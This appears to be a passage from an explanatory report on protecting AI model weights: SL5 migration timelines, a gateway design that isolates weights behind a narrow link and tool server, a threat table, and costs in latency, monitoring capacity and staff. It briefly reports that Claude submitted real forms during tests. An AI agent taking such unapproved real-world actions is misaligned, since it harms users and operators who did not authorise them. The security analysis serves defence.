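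If a laboratory had to move 1,000 workloads in six months, or about 130 working days, its engineers would have to move nearly eight a day. At five a day, the job would take more than nine months. Moving one research team each quarter as a rehearsal would reveal which programs depend on an outside service without anyone having noticed, and would leave fewer workloads to move in the emergency.

OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. If it had started a six-month switch to SL5 that day, it would have finished in February 2027, and until then it would have had to stop using the model or accept weaker protection. To avoid this, a lab has to decide to switch before it has a dangerous model, based on a forecast that may be wrong.

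### A narrow gateway with isolated weights behind it

A public service can't adopt SL5 and keep its customers, but it can isolate the machines that hold the weights from everything except one carefully limited link. A request would travel like this:

1. The customer connects to a gateway on the open internet, which checks the account and filters the request.
2. The gateway converts the request to a simple fixed format, such as plain text with a maximum length, and passes it through the link.
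3. A server with no other route to the internet runs the model and returns tokens under an egress cap.
4. If the model needs a web page, it writes a request, and a separate tool server outside the isolated area fetches the page and sends back the text.
5. The gateway checks the answer and delivers it.

An agent can still search for a flight or read the news through the tool server, which is the only component that connects to the web. Engineers update the gateway as often as they like, but they change the software on the isolated side slowly and only after review.

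| Threat | How much the gateway helps |
|---|---|
| An intruder on the web server copies the weights | A lot, though a busy public service needs a cap loose enough to lose a model in days |
| A malicious file attacks the inference engine | A lot if only text can pass, much less if images and video can |
| An intruder reads customers' conversations | Very little, because the gateway handles them unencrypted |
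| A rival imitates the model from its answers | Not at all without extra monitoring |
| An agent does something harmful on a website | Only as much as the tool server's rules allow |
| A technician attacks the hardware | Not at all |

Conversations at the gateway need separate protection, such as the fixed and publicly logged software in Apple's service. The tool server is harder to secure because it has to act on the outside world. Claude submitted real forms during tests, and isolating its weights would not have prevented this. An operator can let the tool server read pages freely but require the customer's approval before it submits a form or spends money. Customers will find 30 approval requests a day tiresome, and some will approve everything without looking.

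The main drawback for customers is slower responses. If crossing the link and checking the text adds 0.3 seconds, nobody will notice it in one chat answer, but an agent that looks up 50 pages will take 15 seconds longer. Output checks can add more delay. A 400-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second takes eight seconds, and if a filter has to check the whole answer first, the customer sees nothing during that time. Checking 50 tokens at a time reduces the wait to about a second, but the customer may see the beginning of an answer that the filter then cuts off.

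A laboratory that keeps its weights in a few guarded data centres will have some customers 10,000 kilometres away, which adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange. The delay is fine for text but slightly awkward in spoken conversation.

Security controls reduce a service's capacity. If monitoring took as much computing power as it does in OpenAI's research, a service that could handle 1,000 conversations at once could handle only about 830 on the same accelerators. Ordinary chats probably need less monitoring than agents that run code. The operator also can't send extra requests to rented machines at busy times, because the model weights aren't allowed on them.

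Staff also have to be available day and night to approve urgent changes and repair the isolated side. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes about five people, so requiring two people at all times takes about ten. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. That is two cents per user for a service with 100 million users, but $2,000 per customer for a start-up with 1,000. The start-up would probably do better to rent a model from a company that already runs such a gateway.
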